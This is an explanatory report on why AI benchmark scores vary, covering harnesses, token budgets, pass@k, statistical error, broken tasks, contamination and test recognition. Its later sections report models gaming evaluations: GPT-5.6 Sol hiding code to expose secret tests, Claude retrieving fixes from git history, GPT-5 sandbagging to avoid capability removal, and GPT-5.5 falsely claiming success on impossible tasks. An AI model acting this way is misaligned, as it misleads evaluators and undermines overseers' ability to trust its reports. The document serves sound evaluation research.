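There is also a good case for changing the harness, since developers train models to work with particular tools. A common harness may handicap a model that would do better in the product customers buy. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. It also warns that a developer who customises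 the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test.

A lab could meet both needs by publishing two scores, one with a common harness and one with its own. Some critics want outside organisations to run both. Labs can fairly object to the cost of running the test again, but cost doesn't justify omitting the number of trials or tasks, which the lab already knows and could report in one line.

### Dropped tests, late cards and corrections

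Labs also change which benchmarks they report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, has sections on SWE-bench Verified, GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Seven months later, the card for Fable 5.1 has no section on any of these four. Anthropic kept Humanity's Last Exam and the ARC-AGI puzzles, and moved to newer versions of several other benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench.

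Much of this turnover in benchmarks is due to saturation. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the previous version of OSWorld, which left little room to show improvement, but completed only a fifth of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Replacing the old test gave readers better information about the new models. However, someone who wants to know how much Claude improved between February and September has few scores on the same tests to compare. The developer also chooses which tests to drop, and if a new model got worse on one of them, outsiders would find out only by running that test themselves.

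Safety scores have the same problem. OpenAI dropped two older tests from Astra's card, both measuring resistance to malicious instructions, because recent models had saturated them. It also cautions that scores in earlier cards generally can't be compared with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It retested some older models for the new card, which helps, but readers still can't follow a score across several years of cards.

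In 2025, labs sometimes released models before publishing a card, or without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. People were using these models while outsiders had little or no information about the safety testing. OpenAI's decision is the most defensible of the three if GPT-4.1 added no new risks, but outsiders would have looked for evidence of that in the system card.

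OpenAI and Anthropic now publish detailed cards for their flagship models, and OpenAI had Astra's ready on launch day. Both labs also revise their cards after release. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the original tests. Two days after releasing Fable 5 in June, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on several figures, according to the change log in its *System Card* (2026) for the two models. The labels matter because the models have different safeguards.

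Some corrections are trivial, such as a tenth of a point on one of Opus 4.6's image tests. A more serious one concerned Claude Opus 4.5 and ARC-AGI-1, the earliest version of the puzzle benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) originally stated that the company had trained only on the benchmark's public training set. On 24 November 2025 Anthropic corrected this to say that it had mixed the public training and test sets and trained on part of the mixture, which included some of the test set. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on puzzles that the benchmark's owner keeps semi-private, which Anthropic had not trained on.

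## How test conditions and chance change a score

The labs' different methods matter because a score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines the measured quantity as A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B), the expected success rate of model M when it follows procedure π on tasks of type D, with information I, in environment E, using harness H and within budget B. Launch tables usually list the model and the tasks, and leave most of the rest to footnotes. Changing just one of the other terms can move a score by tens of points, and even an identical rerun will usually give a slightly different result.

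### Prompts and hosts

On simple tests, the prompt seems to matter little. Several organisations have written their own prompts for GPQA-Diamond. Some tell the model to think step by step, while others only ask for the letter of the answer. Their default temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses each word, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so a spread of that size can be luck, and Epoch saw about as much variation when it kept the set-up the same.

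Wording matters more for agents. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The agents often handled failed connections and garbled replies well, but could fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning.

Anyone testing an open-weight model also has to choose a company to host it. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which it counted as failures in this experiment. One host never received the correct setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels, and a reader would have attributed this to the model rather than the hosting setup.

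### Tools and the harness

Tools can change what a test measures. ARC Prize doesn't let models run code on its puzzles by default, because it tries to test models and people under the same conditions. In a separate trial, it let GPT-6 Astra run code, and the model wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, the model built one program to find a route and others to handle combat and track the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

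The harness also has to connect those tools to the test properly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison of five harnesses in which one scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

Even two well-built harnesses can give quite different scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. The paper notes that researchers often report gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in models.

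*SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, compared four models in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and neither harness was consistently better. One model, Seed2.1 Pro, did better with Codex in biology and chemistry but with Claude Code in physics. Readers therefore can't correct for the harness by adjusting every score by the same amount.

Changing the harness can also change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how consistently models rank across harnesses. The reliability was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The second estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. Even a reliability of 0.58 would make it risky to rank models using one harness.

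Some apparent harness effects are probably luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tried several agent strategies on 15 customer-service tasks, and Claude Sonnet's score ranged from 53% to 73%. An unchanged rerun of the best combination scored 87%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* therefore compares how much scores change when the harness is switched with how much they change on a plain rerun. It still finds real effects for particular pairings, including a 14-point difference for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash over two runs, but these effects don't carry over from one model to another.

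A harness can also score badly because it is slow. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench, which sets a time limit for each task. Two harnesses running GPT-5.4 were 20 points apart at the default limit, but extending the limit closed the gap. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Timeouts caused more than half of the failed trials at the default limits. Someone who needs a quick answer should still prefer the faster harness, but the original gap was weak evidence of which harness could eventually solve more tasks.

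### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on whether a model completes the levels and how many actions it needs compared with people. People can solve all the games, though not everyone does so efficiently. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

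The dispute over the harness began before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) tried to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored just 7.8%. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

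OpenAI kept the private reasoning and turned on compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. With these two changes, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argued that these settings match how it trains its models and how customers use them.

ARC Prize tested Astra both ways and published the results on launch day. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model keep whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on games that the public cannot see (costs to the nearest thousand dollars):

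| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

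With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better with no reasoning than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness. It was also cheaper at every level. (All of these costs are above the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy.)

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize will publish both kinds of score in future. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to learn any skill a person can, should be able to solve the games using the Standard harness. It calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

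OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark and that the changed settings do not specifically target it.

OpenAI's launch table compares scores from different harnesses. Astra's 99.9% comes from OpenAI's preferred harness, which lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, while Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% come from the Standard harness. OpenAI's harness seems a reasonable way to find out what Astra can do on a test of learning, since people can also remember their reasoning as they play. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison with Sol as 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold difference, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the mismatched figures.

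Opus 5 may also do far better with another harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Opus 5, and TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia let the same model clear every level. These are the vendors' own results, and a harness designed with these games in mind could give the model extra help. If the results hold up, though, a near-perfect score wouldn't distinguish Astra from Opus 5.

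### Reasoning effort and the token budget

With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, but with the Provider Adapter, effort hardly changed the score. The gain from more reasoning can therefore depend on the harness. It can also depend on how much reasoning the model has already done. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two small open-weight models different reasoning budgets on 60 AIME competition problems. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 37.8% with 2,000 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. The first 2,000 extra tokens added nearly nine points, but the next 4,000 added only about seven.

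An agent's score can depend on how many tokens it is allowed to use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack step by step. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports AISI's finding that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. This appears to be a relative gain, so a model that had completed 10 steps would complete up to about 16. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the 100-million-token result is a lower bound on what the models could do.

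One of these ranges, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and can make a model look unable to do work it could have finished with a larger budget.

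The token limit can also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI estimated the length of cyber tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with that budget.

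McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five public benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study. They used one harness and gave each attempt 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual limit. Scores on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam kept rising well past the usual limits. On HealthBench, a medical test, the models stopped improving within the usual limits, probably because they had no good way to check their answers.

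McFadyen and colleagues also let the models resubmit answers up to 999 times. In one version of the experiment, the model was told whether each answer was correct and could stop once it was. Results from that version are more relevant to an attacker, who can see whether an exploit works, than to a doctor asking for advice, who doesn't get that kind of feedback.

Whether a larger budget makes a test fairer depends on who will use the score. A company that would spend five dollars on a task needs to know what the model can do for that amount, while a government worried about a well-funded attacker needs the high-budget result. A curve of scores at different budgets would serve both.

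### Several attempts, and how to combine them

Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a benchmark with probability 0.6 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.3. Its pass@1 is 45%. In four attempts it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.4⁴) of solving an easier task at least once and a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of solving a harder one, so its pass@4 is about 87%. If it had to solve a task in all four attempts to get credit, its score would be about 7%.

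This calculation assumes that every attempt is independent and that the probabilities are known. In real tests, a model often fails the same tasks repeatedly. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had the same 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four, so most of the tasks it failed must have been ones it could rarely or never solve. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so it could solve nearly all the tasks, though not on every attempt.

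Developers often count many attempts in safety tests. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a cybersecurity model, says that OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5 series report hacking challenges as pass@12, using 16 attempts. The standard way to estimate this is to ask how often 12 attempts picked at random from the 16 would include a success. With n attempts and c successes, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

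where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A task that the model solved only once in 16 attempts then counts as 75% solved, and a task it solved five times counts as fully solved. *CT0* accepts such figures as upper bounds for managing risk but argues that they don't belong on the same chart as pass@1.

Pass@k is useful when something can identify the successful attempt, such as a set of software tests. Without that, a user with four different answers still has to choose one. One way is majority voting, also called consensus scoring, which takes the most common answer, as OpenAI did for o1. In the example, if each question has only two possible answers, voting over many attempts gets the easier half right and the harder half wrong, so the score approaches 50%. With 64 attempts it is about 47%, only slightly better than a single attempt.

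Voting can help much more when there are many possible answers, as on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If the model's wrong answers are scattered, the right answer can win with 30% of the votes, and the model in the example could score close to 100%.

In February 2025, xAI's launch of Grok 3 caused a dispute about comparing scores based on different numbers of attempts. xAI's chart for AIME 2025 showed two Grok 3 reasoning models ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. The Grok scores used the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, while the chart gave only a single-attempt score for o3-mini. OpenAI employees complained, and both Grok models scored lower than o3-mini on single attempts. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared only OpenAI's own models.

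In this example, a rival with a pass@1 of 50% would be better on single attempts than the model with 45%. But if the weaker model's wrong answers are scattered, a chart that used voting only for that model could show it near 100% and the rival at 50%. Babuschkin may have had a point about OpenAI's charts, but xAI's comparison was still unfair.

### How much of a score is luck

Even when two testers use identical conditions, a score is uncertain because a benchmark has a limited number of questions. If a model answers each of n independent questions once and gets a share p of them right, the standard error is

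√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far a score typically falls from the model's success rate on questions of that kind. For a score of 50% on 43 problems, the size of the current FrontierMath Tier 4, the standard error is 7.6 points. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, it is 1.8 points. A 95% interval covers about two standard errors on each side, so the 50% score is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

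A comparison of two models can be more precise when both answer the same questions. Suppose that model A scores 82% on 500 tasks and model B scores 79%. If they had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points, and a 3-point lead could easily be luck. But suppose they took the same test, where A solved 25 tasks that B failed, B solved 10 that A failed, and they got the same result on the other 465. A paired comparison uses only the disagreements to estimate the difference, and its standard error is 1.2 points. The lead is now two and a half standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that A is better. Readers can't calculate this from a launch table, because they need both models' results on each task.

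Related questions make a score less certain. If ten tasks come from the same software project, a model that works well with that project's code may solve most of them, so they provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. Suppose 500 tasks come in 50 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same group. The variance of the score is then 2.8 times as large as it would be for unrelated tasks (1 + 9 × 0.2), and the standard error of an 80% score rises from 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points. This is a realistic concern for SWE-bench, whose tasks come from just twelve projects.

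Running each question more often removes only part of the random error in a score. In an invented benchmark of 200 software bugs, a model always solves 120, solves 40 half the time and never solves the other 40. With one trial per bug, the standard error of its 70% score is 3.2 points. Four trials per bug reduce it only to 2.9, and no number of trials can take it below 2.8. Using the same 800 attempts on 800 different bugs would reduce it to 1.6. Extra trials measure the model's performance on these 200 bugs more precisely, but they don't reduce the chance that the benchmark's author happened to choose easy ones.

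Repeated trials are still useful for measuring consistency. The Princeton researchers run each task five times and want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. If two agents have the same average score, one that always fails the same tasks is easier to work with than one that fails unpredictably, because users can learn which tasks not to give it.

Reporting only the best of several runs also inflates a score. On the 200 bugs, the score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The best of five runs would average nearly 72%, although the model's true rate on these bugs is 70%. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team may look harder for faults after a disappointing run than after a good one. Developers can get a similar advantage by entering several versions of a model in an arena and publishing the best.

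OpenAI's policy of reporting "the maximum at any effort" has some of this bias. ARC Prize runs each setting once and doesn't average. Astra's best score with the Provider Adapter was 99.9% at high effort, but it scored 98.4% and 98.6% at the two higher settings. Luck may well explain some of that difference. According to TNW, OpenAI sent journalists a draft announcement that gave the score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort.

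According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed five metrics after publication. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run.

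Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy say a company is "benchmaxxing" when it reruns evaluations under different conditions until its score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, was more sympathetic and said that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published score. That would help, but readers would also need to know how many runs the company made before publishing the first score.

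### These questions, or questions like them

NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy comes from its February 2026 report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue there that evaluators need different calculations for the two. With four trials on each of the 200 bugs, the model's 70% score has a standard error of 0.8 points as an estimate of its accuracy on those bugs, but 2.9 points as an estimate of its accuracy on bugs of this kind in general.

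On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed set of questions) but not in generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of similar questions). A lab could correctly say that its model was better on those 198 questions without having good evidence that it was better at graduate-level science questions in general. NIST also found that the simple standard error overstates the uncertainty about accuracy on the fixed set, because it treats the questions as a random sample.

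Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general-knowledge questions in several languages). They analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of the AI models and the difficulty of the questions together. In a simple version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

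where p is the probability of a correct answer. The method treats the difficulties as a random sample from a larger population of questions, which lets it estimate how the models would do on questions outside the benchmark.

The mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on assumptions about difficulty and ability. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, but if the assumptions are wrong, the narrower intervals may give false confidence.

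The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about tables of penguins and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. When a question was repeated, the models were more consistent on the penguin problems than on the logic problems, but their performance varied more from one penguin problem to the next. To make the scores more precise, repeating questions would therefore help more on the logic problems, and adding questions would help more on the penguin problems.

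On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be difficult for people and for AI models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, a high score on questions labelled "expert" is weak evidence that a model can answer the questions human experts find hard.

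## Faulty tasks, leaked answers and scoring exploits

Repeating a test makes its score more precise, but even a carefully run test can give a wrong score for four reasons. A task may be broken, so that correct work fails or incorrect work passes. The model may have had access to leaked answers, for example by finding them online (contamination). It may exploit the scorer instead of doing the work (reward hacking). Or it may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Broken tasks mostly lower scores, contamination and reward hacking raise them, and recognising the test can do either.

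### Broken tasks

In one SWE-bench Verified task, the model has to change a program that draws diagrams of Python code so that it takes account of type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of data a function expects. The project's own programmers did this by adding a function named get_annotation, and the tests require a function with that name, but the task description doesn't mention it. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails.

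For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI looked for such faults in the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of these tasks were seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as the name get_annotation. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description left out. For example, one task from a mathematics library describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

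The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them, and broken tasks are more common among those. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. If all 82 were unsolvable, a perfect model would score about 84%, about three points above the record at the time, 80.9%.

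These faults remained after a review in which, according to Epoch AI, 93 software developers vetted the tasks for the 2024 release, with three checking each one. Epoch once put the error rate at 5–10%, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, so its audit was good at finding tests that are too strict but bad at finding tests that are too lenient. METR (2026), a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models, looked mainly at successes. It asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 patches by AI models, without telling them who had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had used. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected AI patches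 were just untidy, but others broke something else or didn't fix the bug. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because a human programmer would normally get feedback and try again.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. METR's check is too small to refute OpenAI's audit, since 1 in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. A model can also fail a badly tested task because its patch is wrong. Still, the check suggests that the strict tests lower models' scores by less than OpenAI's 59.4% figure might imply.

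In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents then examined the code and ran the tests for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Unlike the 59.4%, this is a share of the whole public set, but it may be too low because neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks the filter hadn't flagged.

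The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even using the lower count of broken tasks, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 of them. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. The engineers judged them to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found them in only 4.1%. A model could also have guessed what a strict test required, or seen the answer before.

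OpenAI competes on both benchmarks it audited. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions, which is a different problem from the broken tasks OpenAI found. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, The Decoder pointed out a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make a company's rivals look better. The motive is plausible, but the tasks are public, so anyone can check that the tests require get_annotation without having to trust OpenAI. OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model, and withdrawing its advice after five months reflected poorly on the company.

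Epoch AI's audit of its FrontierMath benchmark found an even larger share of faulty tasks. When it released the benchmark, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, which together made up 42% of the original 350.

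Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected version while the rankings stayed similar. The old scores were therefore still useful for comparing models, but they understated how much mathematics the models could do.

The errors also affected a forecast. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* combined more than a hundred runs by different models. Together, the runs had solved 57% of the private problems in the three easier tiers, and Epoch estimated that unlimited attempts would solve less than 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were beyond the models of the time. Epoch has since corrected or removed 43% of the problems in those tiers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the new version. Newer models are better at mathematics, but some problems that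 had seemed too hard probably had wrong answers in the key.

### Leaked answers

The most direct way to detect contamination is to test whether a model can reproduce benchmark material from memory. OpenAI tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash this way on SWE-bench Verified. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the official fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out what the tested model had memorized. OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't given the answers away. All three tested models reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when the prompt contained only the task's ID.

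This is strong evidence that some of the tasks were in the models' training data, but it doesn't show how many points the models gained as a result. A model may have memorized a fix it could have worked out anyway, or it may score higher because of training data it can't reproduce.

Success on a task that should be nearly impossible is another warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had put in this category. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a setting called edit_only that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced this setting around version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered that too, so this isn't necessarily cheating. But the 31 tasks account for 6.2 points of its score, more than the usual gap between the top models. Unfair tests and leaked answers make each other worse, because a model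 that has seen the official fix knows what the tests require.

Models can also look up answers during a test. In June 2026 Cursor, which sells coding tools and has its own model, used an AI agent to review records of runs on SWE-bench Pro. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Cursor found that in 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, the model had retrieved the fix from the web or from the project's git history, the record of every change to its code. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

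The 63% figure makes the problem look worse than it was. Looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell only 14 points in the second run, when the model couldn't look anything up. It could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without help. The 73.0% may still be too high, though, because blocking access doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

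Epoch AI takes similar precautions when it runs SWE-bench Verified. It cuts off the network and deletes the part of the git history that contains the human solution.

### Exploiting the scorer

METR has had particular trouble with reward hacking in its measurements of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. AISI's estimates for cyber tasks are similar but use an 80% success rate. METR normally counts a task as failed if it catches the model cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method the task forbids.

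METR's preliminary estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if the exploits counted as successes, according to Smith in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article.

The effect was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that would reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

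To see why the rule matters, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate could be 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on what the tester does with the four:

| Treatment of cheating | Invented example | Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 3 of 6 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
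| Count as success | 7 of 10 (70%) | Over 270 hours | – |

Each of these rules has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure penalises a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives a model credit for long programming tasks it may be unable to do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval is so wide.

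METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from Sol's other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The standard rule's estimate of 11.3 hours fits that judgement best. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. OpenAI supplied some of Sol's other benchmark results and had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

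Even the standard rule works only if the tester notices the cheating, because an undetected exploit counts as a success. METR also believes the wording of the prompt and the tasks affects how often models cheat. Two testers could therefore get different horizons for the same model if one wrote clearer rules.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging. This could make a dangerous model look safe. In a test of honesty or obedience, the model could instead score higher if it behaves better when it thinks it is being watched.

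Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looks for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by giving a model a reason to fail and comparing its answers with those it gives without one. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed.

GPT-5.5 did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in one of Apollo's tests. OpenAI's system card reports that the model had an incentive to score below 50% but answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. However, in 52% of the samples, the model expressed at least moderate suspicion that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In some samples, it identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception. When Apollo removed the incentive, the share of samples expressing suspicion was 0%, so the incentive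 probably caused the suspicion.

The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag in this test. It is much weaker evidence of what the model would do if it believed the incentive was real, because a model that recognises a sandbagging test can pass by answering correctly. The 52% figure also doesn't mean that half the answers were dishonest.

The other 48% of the samples, in which the model voiced no suspicion, are somewhat reassuring. Even if they included all the wrong answers, the model got more than 99% of them right, so its good performance didn't depend on voicing suspicion. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Forkast claims that a later OpenAI model had learned not to voice such suspicions. It also reports that in about 70% of the samples from one sandbagging test, that model was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, so a model that tries to tailor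 its behavior to a test may not succeed.

Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave well, either. Across Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 voiced such suspicions in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. Yet when Apollo gave it an impossible programming task, it falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether that had happened, an evaluator would need to see how the developer trains and monitors its models.

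### The trade-off of private test sets

Private test sets are the obvious remedy for contamination, and OpenAI recommends that more developers and academics write them. But they don't stop a model from recognising a test, and they prevent reward hacking only if the model can't access the answers or the grading code during the test.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Errors in FrontierMath went largely uncorrected for a year and a half, while Epoch believed that at most a tenth of the problems were affected. Outside mathematicians could not check the problems. METR, by contrast, didn't need OpenAI's permission to show SWE-bench Verified patches to the projects' maintainers.

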